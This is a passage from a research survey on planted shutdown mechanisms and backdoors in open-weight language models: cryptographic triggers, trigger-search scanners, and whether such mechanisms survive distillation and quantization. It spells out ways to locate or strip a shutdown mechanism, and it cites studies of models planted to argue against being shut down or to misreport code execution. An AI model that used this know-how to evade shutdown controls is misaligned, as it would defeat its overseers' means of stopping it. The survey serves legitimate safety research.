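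"Undetectable" has a narrow meaning here. Someone who can only send inputs to the model can't tell it from the original, because finding even one input on which the two differ would mean forging a signature. Someone who reads all the weights can't find such an input either, but may well notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge this and don't try to hide the check. They describe a version that needs only four layers and might look more like a trained network, but they don't prove that it would escape notice. Anyone who finds the check can cut it out of the network without a valid signature.

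Their second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights, but only in very simple networks. The first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes, and only the second layer learns. Each unit in the first layer computes cos(2π(*g* · *x* + *b*)), where *x* is the input, *g* a random vector and *b* a random shift. The company draws the vectors *g* from a distribution that looks like ordinary noise but has a secret direction *s*. For every *g*, the product *g* · *s* is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *s* to the input therefore moves each cosine by half a cycle:

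cos(2π(*g* · (*x* + *s*) + *b*)) ≈ −cos(2π(*g* · *x* + *b*))

Every unit changes sign, so the decision flips. Telling these vectors from real noise would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers expect to be hard even for quantum computers. But anyone who sees one application before and after the change can subtract one version from the other to get *s*.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) combines the strengths of both constructions. It assumes that the developer scrambles every model before release with indistinguishability obfuscation, which makes a program unreadable without changing what it does. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody could then tell a backdoored model from a clean one, even with the weights, or make new triggers from old ones. The paper extends the idea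 to language models but is purely theoretical. An obfuscated model would probably also be very hard to fine-tune, which would remove much of the reason for publishing weights.

An announced shutdown gains little from being undetectable in this sense, because everyone already knows it exists. It matters more whether somebody can set it off without the trigger. The backdoors in *Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns et al., 2024) are designed to prevent this. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) explains that this method compiles cryptographic operations directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Anyone can then inspect the weights, but there may be no efficient way to work out which inputs activate the backdoor. If the backdoor compared a hash of the input with a stored value, for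 example, guessing a random 128-bit trigger would take about 10³⁸ attempts. Someone who located the hashing circuit could presumably still disable it, as with the signature check.

Most of these guarantees apply only to the model as released. The exception is the signature check, which ordinary data never activates. If it uses hard on-off gates, its gradient on that data is zero, so fine-tuning doesn't change it. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the constructions that hide in the weights can survive further training. Kalavasis and colleagues' theorem applies to a fixed set of weights, as does Draguns and colleagues' result that their backdoors are unelicitable.

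### Why training cannot install a cryptographic trigger

Kaneko proves that a developer who plants a shutdown by training on labelled examples can't get this kind of protection. Suppose a training procedure takes a number of inputs, each labelled as a trigger or not, and produces a model that reacts correctly to new ones. Someone else with equally many labelled inputs of the same kind can run the same procedure and get a model that recognises the trigger just as well. Anyone with enough of these examples can therefore recover any rule that training can plant.

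Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. The rule multiplied each number by a secret weight and counted the list as a trigger if the sum left a remainder of 512 or more after division by 1,024. In the easy version, only one secret position in the list mattered. After training on 10,000 triggered examples, the backdoored models told triggers from other inputs with 86 to 94% accuracy, and models trained to reconstruct the rule reached 85 to 93%. In the hard version, all 16 positions mattered, and both sets of models performed at chance. The backdoored models had partly memorised their training examples but hadn't learned the rule.

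The proof assumes that the remover has a supply of labelled triggers, but the remover has none if the trigger is one secret phrase that the developer has never used. Kaneko tried to get around this by running an existing trigger-search tool on the backdoored model and labelling each suggested input by whether the backdoor fired. When the trigger was one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight strings it took roughly three times as many examples, and with ten it mostly failed. However, Kaneko gave the tool an important advantage by telling it what response to look for.

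The developer must therefore choose between a trained trigger, which sits among the model's other learned behaviours but has no cryptographic protection, and a cryptographic trigger, which has to be added another way, such as by writing the weights directly. Weights written directly may stand out, as the enormous ones in the Self-Destruct trapdoor do.

### Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

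Even a perfectly hidden trigger may not protect the shutdown. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare their approach to washing hands, which gets rid of germs that nobody can see. They illustrate it with a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers up to a fixed size, wrapping round at the limit, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. Instead of asking it for *x* + *y*, a user picks a random number *u* and has the program compute

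(*x* + *u*) + (*y* − *u*)

This takes three operations, so about 39% of attempts contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.85³). Because most attempts are right, the user can repeat the calculation with new values of *u* and take the most common answer, without knowing which inputs the program gets wrong.

The same idea can neutralise a backdoor when the correct answers follow a simple pattern, such as lying close to a linear function of the input. In the linear case, to check the answer at a point that may contain a trigger, the user queries the model at two random points on a straight line through it and extrapolates. Repeating this and taking the median gives a reliable answer, since random points almost never contain the trigger. The method needs no labelled data or access to the weights, but small errors in the model's answers can grow in proportion to the number of input dimensions. The paper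 also proves versions for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees.

Nobody has found a pattern of this kind in the correct continuation of a text. The team describes its results as preliminary evidence. A rough equivalent for a chatbot would be a second program that rewords every prompt. Rewording would break up a secret phrase, but not a trigger based on the topic.

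Targeted latent adversarial training is a more direct threat to a planted shutdown. It disturbs a model's internal vectors to push it towards an unwanted response while training it not to give that response. Someone using it to remove the shutdown has to know the response but not the trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the method made backdoor removal more effective in the models tested, where ordinary safety training had been unreliable.

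### Searching trained models for triggers

The largest organised effort to find planted triggers was TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started in 2020. Teams competed to identify backdoored models in a hidden test set. In the final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues describe two main strategies. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the weights. It is fast, but works best on small models with reference models for comparison, and gets much worse as models grow. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that activates the backdoor. It takes far more computing, but was arguably the most successful approach.

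The report describes the traditional methods as obsolete for large language models, because there are so many possible inputs and because a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. It also calls complete removal an unsolved problem, since a defender can't be sure that a cleaned model contains no remnants. This somewhat favors a developer who wants a shutdown mechanism to last, but someone trying to remove the mechanism only needs to stop it from working.

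The number of possible inputs is indeed enormous. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion two-token triggers and more than 10²² five-token ones. Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) present in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, narrows the search by getting the model to leak its training data. The searcher has only the model's files, and knows neither the trigger nor the planted response. They prompt the model with the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, then let it continue under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce the examples that planted the backdoor, including the trigger. The scanner collects fragments that recur and tests each one for three signs:

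- The model processes the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
- The output becomes more predictable.
- The output differs sharply from what the model would normally write.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models poisoned with fixed-response backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could still be around 20%.

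A shutdown that always prints the same message would be a good target for this scanner. One that produces gibberish might escape it, because its output is less predictable. A shutdown that the developer writes directly into the weights, like the passcode version of the Self-Destruct trapdoor, might also escape, because there are no training examples to leak. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers planted as fingerprints. Triggers based on context may also leak very little. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the leakage idea on a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter and found only one related output in 512.

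The searcher often doesn't need the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted a five-token trigger in several models and then tried random parts of it. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Trying every token in the vocabulary once would expose such a model, however long the full trigger was. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model usually needed at least three of the five tokens, and Phi-4-mini models were harder to set off with fragments. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words can also set off the backdoor in two 7-billion-parameter models. A developer could train the model to ignore near matches, which would also reduce accidental halts.

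Another approach is to search for the planted response instead of the trigger. In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues append each token in the vocabulary to about 20 ordinary prompts, as the first token of the response. Given the right first token, a backdoored model tends to continue with the same planted sentence for every prompt, while a clean model's continuation varies with the prompt. The search requires the model's output probabilities but no prior knowledge of the backdoor.

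Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 language models and reached an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for adapted versions of earlier methods. ROC-AUC is the chance that a backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. The false-alarm rate depends on the chosen threshold. BAIT also scored 1.00 in a TrojAI round on language models, yet the programme's conclusion was pessimistic. This is probably because BAIT looks mainly for fixed responses, whereas the programme's report also covers subtler attacks. If a shutdown ended the answer with a single stop token, BAIT would have no planted sentence to follow.

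### What an announcement gives away

Keeping the response secret matters as much as keeping the trigger secret. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The searcher has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean version of the model, and doesn't know whether there is a backdoor. In a LessWrong post, Hughes and colleagues argue that the search is impossible without knowing the behaviour, because models already contain countless harmless conditional behaviours, such as answering in Spanish when asked, and nothing distinguishes the planted one from these.

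If a shutdown mechanism is public, the searcher has this information from the start. A law requiring such a mechanism would have to specify what it does, and a developer advertising one would probably do the same. The searcher can then concentrate on inputs that make the model stop.

Even with that knowledge, the searches in *ToxScreen* had mixed results. The simplest test added each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the planted trigger, to some 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. It recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. A real searcher would have a harder task, because the test's list already included the trigger and every candidate was inserted in the position used in training. Three methods that used gradients to construct a trigger never recovered the planted one and instead found general-purpose jailbreaks, which get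 past a model's refusals without any backdoor. Another method, which measured how sharply a token changed the model's reliance on the weights behind refusal, recovered 42% of triggers.

False alarms were common. Many unrelated tokens also made the backdoored models comply with harmful requests, and in one 4-billion-parameter model the planted trigger ranked only in the middle of the list. Reese and colleagues describe a similar problem with "natural trojans", weaknesses that a model picks up from its training data without anyone planting them. A search for a shutdown trigger might produce fewer false alarms, because ordinary models rarely stop abruptly for no reason. False alarms also matter less to someone removing the trigger than to an auditor, for whom wrongly accusing a supplier would be a serious mistake. The person removing it can train away ten harmless triggers along with the real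 one, provided the model stays useful.

Someone who finds a working trigger can then look for the parts of the model that respond to it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch language when they receive a trigger. Internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Removing some features suppressed the switch, and activating others produced it without the trigger. The researchers already knew the trigger, so someone trying to remove the mechanism without knowing it would have to find these features another way.

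Someone who holds the weights may be able to detect a hidden behaviour by fine-tuning the model, even without knowing the trigger. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a small, randomly chosen fraction of a model's weights on open examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour under some hidden condition should learn it more easily than one that doesn't. The searcher therefore needs examples of the behaviour and a baseline for comparison.

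They planted five behaviours in copies of Qwen3-8B, including arguing against being shut down. Each appeared only when the model's instructions suggested that nobody would review its answers. Ten kinds of prompting attack failed to distinguish these models from controls. After 5% of the weights were fine-tuned, all five models showed their behaviour more strongly than the controls did. The method also distinguished the original Qwen3-14B from seven models in an outside test suite, although the team had chosen ones that showed their behaviour clearly. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which nobody had deliberately backdoored, training 5% of the adapter weights brought out 64% as much false reporting of code execution as training all of them. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier search hadn't found in the model.

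Kane and colleagues give no overall detection or false-alarm rate, and they didn't compare their method with others in a realistic audit. The method also reveals a behaviour without its trigger, which adds little if the developer has already announced the shutdown. But it might help a blind remover tell when the mechanism is gone. The remover could fine-tune a small part of the cleaned model on examples of halting, and do the same to a similar model that never had a shutdown. If the cleaned model learned to halt much faster, some of the mechanism would probably still be there. Nobody has tested this on a planted shutdown, and a model might keep a trace of the behaviour even after its trigger had stopped working.

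## Whether a student model inherits the mechanism in distillation

If someone trying to remove a shutdown mechanism can't tell whether the cleaned model still contains it, they could instead train a new model on the old one's outputs. Most people who distill a model only want a smaller, cheaper one that keeps most of the teacher's ability, and they may not know that the teacher contains a shutdown mechanism. In both cases, what the student can learn depends heavily on the type of distillation.

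### Text and full probabilities

In text distillation, the teacher answers a set of prompts and the student trains on the answers like any other text. *DITTO* (2025), which uses this method to copy a watermark, gives the standard objective of making the teacher's text as probable as possible. Written as a loss, this is

L_text = −Σ_t log p_S(x_t)

Here x_t is the token at position *t*, and p_S is the probability that the student gives it after reading everything before it.

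In full-probability distillation, usually called logit distillation, the student also learns how likely the teacher considered every other token:

L_full = Σ_t Σ_v p_T(v) × log(p_T(v) / p_S(v))

The inner sum covers every token *v* in the vocabulary, and it is zero only when the student and teacher assign the same probability to each token. Anyone who has the teacher's weights can compute its probabilities, so an open-weight teacher allows both methods. Full-probability distillation works best when the two models share a vocabulary.

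Averaged over enough text sampled from the teacher, the two losses differ only by a constant, so they train the student towards the same probabilities. But faint patterns take far more text to show up in samples than in full probabilities. Suppose a planted refusal raises the chance that an ordinary answer begins with "Sorry" from 0.1% to 0.5%. In 3,000 sampled answers, about 15 would begin that way instead of three. With full probabilities, the shift would be present in the training data for all 3,000.

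### Why a rare trigger stays behind

A student can't learn a response to a phrase that never appears in its training data, unless the planted behaviour also affects the teacher's other outputs. Suppose a developer picks a shutdown phrase of five random tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000. Because the phrase is random, any five-token stretch of text has the same probability of matching it, 1/32,000⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻²³. A billion tokens of distillation data contain about a billion such stretches, so the chance that the phrase appears is roughly one in 34 trillion.

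In *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025), De Muri, Vero and colleagues tested six existing backdoors that make Llama 2 models answer harmful requests. They distilled each backdoored model into a clean Llama 2 7B chat model, training the student on the teacher's full output probabilities for prompts from the Alpaca instruction dataset. The triggers' success rates ranged from 10 to 93% in the teachers but did not exceed 6% in any student. The strongest backdoor fell from 93% to 2%. The triggers appeared in about 1% of the distillation prompts or in none.

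### Triggers made of common words

De Muri and colleagues then designed a trigger for distillation, made of three words that are each common in the expected data but rarely appear together. Suppose each word appears independently in 5% of 50,000 prompts. About 7,100 prompts then contain at least one of the words, but only about six contain all three. The teacher almost never shows the planted behaviour openly, but each single word shifts the teacher's output probabilities slightly towards it, and the student learns from thousands of these small shifts.

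The table gives results for distillation on Alpaca, with trigger words also chosen from Alpaca. The planted response was either to answer in French or to comply with harmful requests.

| Teacher and student | Planted response | Teacher with trigger | Student with trigger | Student without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | French | 90% | 63% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | French | 83% | 50% | 2% |
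| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | French | 90% | 69% | 3% |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | Harmful answers | 96% | 25% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | Harmful answers | 98% | 63% | 45% |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | Harmful answers | 98% | 21% | 21% |

The French backdoor transferred cleanly, even to a model from another company, but the harmful backdoor transferred cleanly only between the two Llama 2 models. The Mistral student answered harmful requests equally often with and without the trigger, so it had lost some of its safety training without learning to respond to the trigger. A shutdown mechanism that transferred this way would halt the student at random, whether or not the trigger was present.

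Transfer also depended on the data. De Muri and colleagues removed every Alpaca prompt containing a trigger word, and the backdoor grew stronger in the student as they gradually put the prompts back. Most of the effect came from prompts with exactly one of the three trigger words. Triggers chosen from general data often worked with other datasets, but for the French response, triggers chosen from mathematics problems transferred poorly to other subjects. In a Llama 3 pair, choosing trigger words from three datasets instead of one raised the backdoor's success rate from 8% to 60% in a student distilled on real user conversations.

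A refusal is closer to a shutdown than either of these responses. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in teacher models so that four triggers produced a fixed refusal sentence: three common words, the made-up word "BadMagic" and two random five-digit numbers. The teachers refused at least 98% of triggered prompts. The team then distilled the teachers into student models on 3,000 ordinary questions that gave the students no examples of the backdoor. The table shows how often the students refused when the trigger was present.

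| Teacher and student | Text, all triggers | Full probabilities, common words | Full probabilities, rare triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-1.7B | 2–3% | 69% | 11–17% |
| Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-0.6B | 0% | 19% | 7–11% |
| Gemma-4B to Gemma-4B | 2–3% | 86% | 42–46% |
| Gemma-4B to Gemma-2B | 0–2% | 57% | 17–27% |

Distillation on the teacher's text transferred almost nothing. When students were trained on the teacher's full probabilities, even the rare triggers partly worked, although De Muri and colleagues had found almost no transfer for rare triggers. The planted response may explain the difference, because students already refuse some requests, while safety training makes them resist harmful ones. Another possible explanation is that the students learned to refuse any prompt containing an odd string. Mansurov and colleagues ran most settings only once, so the exact rates are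 uncertain.

No student reproduced the planted sentence exactly. The students refused in their own words, and an AI judge had to identify the refusals. A shutdown that relied on outside software to detect one exact stop message would have failed in every student, including the one that refused 86% of the time.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a student model can acquire a trait from data with no apparent connection to it. They instructed a teacher model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and filtered out anything else. A student trained on the numbers began to name owls as its favourite animal. The trait transferred when teacher and student came from the same starting model, but not, for example, between GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model.

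The reason lies in how the gradient works when both models start from the same weights. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, derive the algebra for networks with two separate sets of outputs. In a simpler version, let Δ be the change to the shared starting weights that gave the teacher its trait. Let *J* be the matrix of rates at which the outputs on the distillation prompts change with each weight. For a small Δ, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by *J*Δ. If the student minimises half the squared difference, its first step is

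*s* = η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ

and the overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

*s* · Δ = η‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about. If Δ came from a single gradient step towards the trait, the student's step also moves it towards the trait or leaves the trait unaffected.

The overlap is zero if the planted change has no effect on the distillation outputs. In the earlier example of a single shutdown unit, the weight *w* matters only when the phrase is present, so changing *w* alone would make *J*Δ zero on ordinary prompts, and the student would learn nothing about the change. A trigger with no effect in ordinary use would therefore not transfer to the student, but the rare triggers of Mansurov and colleagues evidently had some effect.

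The argument also covers only one small training step from shared starting weights, while real training takes thousands of steps. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested the effect over a full training run. The teacher learned to read handwritten digits. The student learned only to match the teacher's three spare outputs, which the teacher's training had not used, on images of random noise. The student could then read digits with 55% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. The gradient for matching the spare outputs had a positive cosine similarity with the gradient for reading digits on 78% of steps, but the average was below 0.01. Removing this shared component reduced accuracy to 10%.

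A teacher's spare outputs on noise reveal an unusual amount about it. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), ordinary networks passed on far less when the student matched only the teacher's answers to a normal task. The teachers read digits correctly but confused trousers with sandals in a separate set of clothing pictures, and the students trained only on the digit answers. Convolutional students, a common design for image tasks, inherited essentially none of the confusion. A very narrow network of a simpler type inherited about 41% of it, and wider versions inherited less.

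### Can a hidden condition pass too?

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, showed that a backdoor can pass from teacher to student through numbers alone. They trained Qwen3.5-9B teachers to answer in French when the prompt mentioned a woman's name. The students started from the same model and trained on about 90,000 number sequences, which contained neither names nor French. When trained on the teacher's probabilities over number tokens, the students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name (15 to 39% across the three students) and on no other prompts.

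Text alone also worked, but it took 4.5 million sequences, 50 times as many. The backdoor first appeared after about 3.4 million training examples, peaked at 17% and ended at 8.5%. Mansurov and colleagues used only 3,000 examples, so their near-zero results for text don't rule out transfer in a much larger run. However, Dubiński and colleagues made transfer easier by keeping the half of the sequences most characteristic of the teacher and training only the attention layers. Women's names are also a broad category that the model already knows, unlike a random string.

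Other experiments have produced conflicting results on how general subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that it disappeared under full fine-tuning and usually needed the same system prompt in training and testing. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers about favourite animals when given the system prompt used in its training, and in 13% without it. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that preferences passed from teacher to student under full fine-tuning in a model with 160 million parameters.

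Tang and colleagues also found transfer between models that started from different weights. When students learned from number sequences, this transfer was usually much weaker than between models that started from the same weights. Among small Pythia models, 97% of students sharing the teacher's starting model showed a stronger preference than any control student, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. The share fell to 19%, with a median gain of 0.8 points, when both the initial weights and the order of the training data differed. But sharing a starting model gave no consistent advantage when students wrote ordinary text and were trained on the teacher's full probabilities for each token. Choosing an unrelated student therefore makes inheritance less likely in some settings but doesn't rule it out.

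A student model seems more likely to inherit a general disposition than a secret condition. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the student mainly learns a single direction in its internal vectors and doesn't inherit traits that no such direction captures. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, trace the transfer to meaningless quirks in the weights that both models share. When they added the same random noise to teacher and student, transfer grew 1.9 times stronger in a Gemma model and 1.3 times stronger in a Llama model. Ordinary prose can convey a disposition without shared quirks. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) cites experiments in which biases passed between model families and others in which a bias survived faithful paraphrasing.

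### Visible behaviour without the hidden ability

A student can also learn all of a teacher's visible behavior without inheriting its suppressed abilities. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, then used unlearning methods to suppress its Korean. A little fine-tuning on Korean brought the language back. They then distilled the suppressed model into a new model with random starting weights, using the teacher's full output probabilities. The student learned the English, but when fine-tuned on Korean it picked up the language much more slowly than its teacher had, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen Korean.

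A control experiment by Lee and colleagues shows that a student's starting weights affected how fast it later learned Korean. They trained two students to match a model that had never learned Korean. One student started with random weights and the other with the weights of the original bilingual model. Both came to match the teacher's outputs almost perfectly, but the student that started from the bilingual model then learned Korean far faster.

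This suggests that a student trained from random weights would not inherit most hidden mechanisms, even if it learned from the teacher's full probabilities. A student may be more likely to inherit a shutdown mechanism than a language, though, because the mechanism takes much less information to describe. Training from random weights also takes a lot of computing. Lee and colleagues found a less demanding version in which the student starts from a partly scrambled copy of the teacher. On small language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest setting of this method matched a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80% of the computing. On Gemma-2-2B, a more realistic test, general knowledge scores fell by almost 5% on average, which Lee and colleagues attribute to too little distillation data.

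### Watermarks pass because every answer carries them

Text watermarks transfer far more reliably than secret triggers, because the teacher's ordinary answers contain them. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) cites tests in which students trained on watermarked text showed a pattern so strong that the probability of it arising by chance was below 10⁻³⁰. *TextSeal* (2026) reports that all three watermarks it tested passed reliably to a student. The test gives the student each passage from its training data and records the token the student ranks as most likely at every position. A student that has learned the watermark picks the tokens favoured by the secret key more often than chance would predict. The test counts each short context only once, so that copying a pattern from earlier in the passage does not count as evidence of the watermark.

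A distiller can try to remove the watermark before or after training. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* lists paraphrasing and translation into another language and back among the known ways to remove a watermark from text, and a distiller could apply either to the training data. After training, ordinary fine-tuning may be enough, as it was for the distilled watermark that Gloaguen and colleagues tested. Paraphrasing would be less effective against a shutdown triggered by a topic, because rewording changes neither the topic nor the refusal.

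### What each shutdown design would pass on

Nobody has distilled a model with a planted shutdown to see what its student inherits, but the designs themselves allow some predictions. The Self-Destruct trapdoor can't pass through text, because the overflow comes from enormous weights that the student doesn't have. If the teacher is a Llama-3 model with greedy decoding, the student might learn to answer harmful requests with the same rows of exclamation marks, but without the overflow that causes them in the teacher. On such prompts, distillation with full probabilities would produce NaNs, which the distiller would probably remove. Operations added to the teacher's computation graph wouldn't transfer either, because the student's graph doesn't contain them.

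A student trained on the teacher's text inherits a shutdown triggered by a secret phrase only if the data contain the phrase or the training run is very large. Training on the teacher's full output probabilities might transfer part of the mechanism, especially if the two models are closely related. A developer could make transfer more likely by building the phrase from common words, but this would also cause false halts. With the illustrative frequencies above, one prompt in 8,000 would contain all three words by chance.

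Unlike rare triggers, topics and long conversations often appear in ordinary data. In fine-tuning, such examples show the model continuing normally, which trains the shutdown away. In distillation, the teacher writes the answers, so the examples show it stopping and teach the student to stop. A rare trigger therefore makes the shutdown more likely to survive fine-tuning but less likely to survive distillation, and a common trigger has the opposite effect. Even with a common trigger, the distiller can delete every answer in which the teacher stopped.

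A password lock could survive distillation better than it would survive fine-tuning. Without the password, the teacher gives only weak answers, and a fresh student trained on them should be just as weak, with no hidden ability to unlock. But someone with the password could collect strong answers, leave the password out of the training prompts, and train a strong student with no lock.

A student distilled from a model built to fail under fine-tuning probably won't inherit that property, because the failure depends on how the teacher's weights respond to training, and distillation doesn't change those weights. Students are most likely to inherit trained acceptance of shutdown, because it can show in ordinary conversation and affects the teacher's behavior generally. But a student might learn only to talk about shutdown as the teacher does, without learning to accept it.

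The distiller of an open-weight model chooses the prompts, the filter, the type of distillation and the student, and the developer has no control over these choices, which decide whether the student inherits the mechanism. Routine distillers often train a smaller model from the same family on the teacher's full output probabilities, which gives a planted behaviour its best chance of carrying over. Someone who wants to remove the shutdown mechanism can instead train an unrelated model on the teacher's text, though this costs more or produces a weaker model.

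## What quantization does to planted behaviours

Quantization rounds the weights of an existing network, whereas distillation trains a new one. Well-trained triggers usually survive the rounding, but weaker edits can disappear, and some behaviours appear only in the rounded copy.

### Rounding to a grid

A quantization program divides the weights into blocks and sets a scale for each block, often from its largest weight. In a simple scheme, if that weight has size *s* and each weight gets *N* bits, the program places 2^*N* evenly spaced levels between −*s* and *s*. The gap between neighbouring levels is

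Δ = 2*s* / (2^*N* − 1)

and each weight moves to the nearest level. With *s* = 0.8 and four bits, the 16 levels are 1.6/15 ≈ 0.107 apart. Suppose that planting a shutdown changed one weight by 0.01. The weight ends up on a different level only if that small move crosses the midpoint between two levels, which happens about 9% of the time (0.01/0.107). Otherwise the quantized weight is the same as if nobody had planted anything. With eight bits the gap is only 0.0063, so a change of 0.01 always moves the weight by at least one level.

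Rounding to four bits therefore tends to erase a small edit to a single weight, but an edit larger than the gap between levels (0.107) always changes the rounded value. An edit spread over millions of weights partly survives because some of them move to a new level, each jumping by the full 0.107. The average change is still about 0.01, but it comes entirely from 9% of the weights, so the quantized model keeps only a rough copy of the edit.

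Block size also matters, because one large weight widens the gaps between the values that every weight in its block can be rounded to. *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* (2026) measured this with an unplanted fingerprint based on how a model handles repeated tokens. At eight bits, 90% of the pattern matched the original. At four bits, only 1% matched with one scale per output channel, while 18% matched with one scale for every 128 weights, which is closer to common practice.

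The popular methods differ mainly in their levels and scales. LLM.int8() uses eight bits for most values and keeps unusually large ones in FP16, a 16-bit format. NF4 has 16 levels, packed more closely near zero, where most weights lie. Users can apply either while loading a model. GPTQ and AWQ use sample text to reduce the rounding error. The k-quant formats, which use two to six bits, search for scales that fit each block well. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab et al., 2025) reports more than 70,000 k-quant models on Hugging Face and over 100 million downloads. Often a third party converts the model and uploads the result, so the developer never handles the file that people run.

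### Why trained triggers usually survive

*CTCC* (2025) introduces a fingerprint that responds when users contradict themselves, for example by saying they dislike water and later saying they drank three bottles of it. The fingerprint worked every time at 16, 8 and 4 bits, on both Llama 2 and Mistral. So did Instructional Fingerprinting, and Chain & Hash never fell below its original 90%. ProFlingo searches for prompts that happen to draw a peculiar answer from one model, without planting anything in it. Its success rate on Mistral fell from 92% to 73% at 4 bits.

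Planted answers probably hold up better because training gives them a large lead over the alternatives, which rounding would have to overturn. Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *From Construction to Injection*, explicitly aim for this lead when they edit a fingerprint into a model. They also accept several answers to each secret question, so the fingerprint can still be recognised if later changes weaken some of them. A shutdown that produces gibberish can likewise tolerate changes to its output, since any gibberish will do, but one that relies on an exact stop message cannot.

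The text watermarks that Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues tested also survived 4-bit quantization almost intact. The fingerprint in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* remained detectable with 8-bit and 4-bit weights. But the fingerprint in *RAFP* (2025) held at 8 bits and weakened significantly at 4 bits. The 4-bit model's general knowledge score fell too, making it less useful.

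*CTCC* tested quantization only on newly fingerprinted models. Many users fine-tune a model before quantizing it. If fine-tuning has already weakened a trigger, the planted response has a smaller margin over other outputs, so quantization could disable it more easily.

### Unlearning that rounding undoes

Unlearning, which trains a model to lose a piece of knowledge, is much more fragile. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tried to remove knowledge of BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels from models. When they used methods that also protected other knowledge, the models kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization.

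The table shows how closely the models' continuations matched the real text of the novels, on a scale from 0 to 100. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the text to be forgotten. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats that text as an answer to avoid.

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent, plus training on related text | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
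| Gradient ascent, staying close to the original's probabilities | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO, plus training on related text | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO, staying close to the original's probabilities | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

Quantizing to 8 bits made little difference. On the news articles, GPTQ and AWQ did no better than plain 4-bit rounding, even though they use sample text to reduce errors. Gradient ascent without any protection for other knowledge resisted quantization, but only because it had also wiped out the model's useful knowledge.

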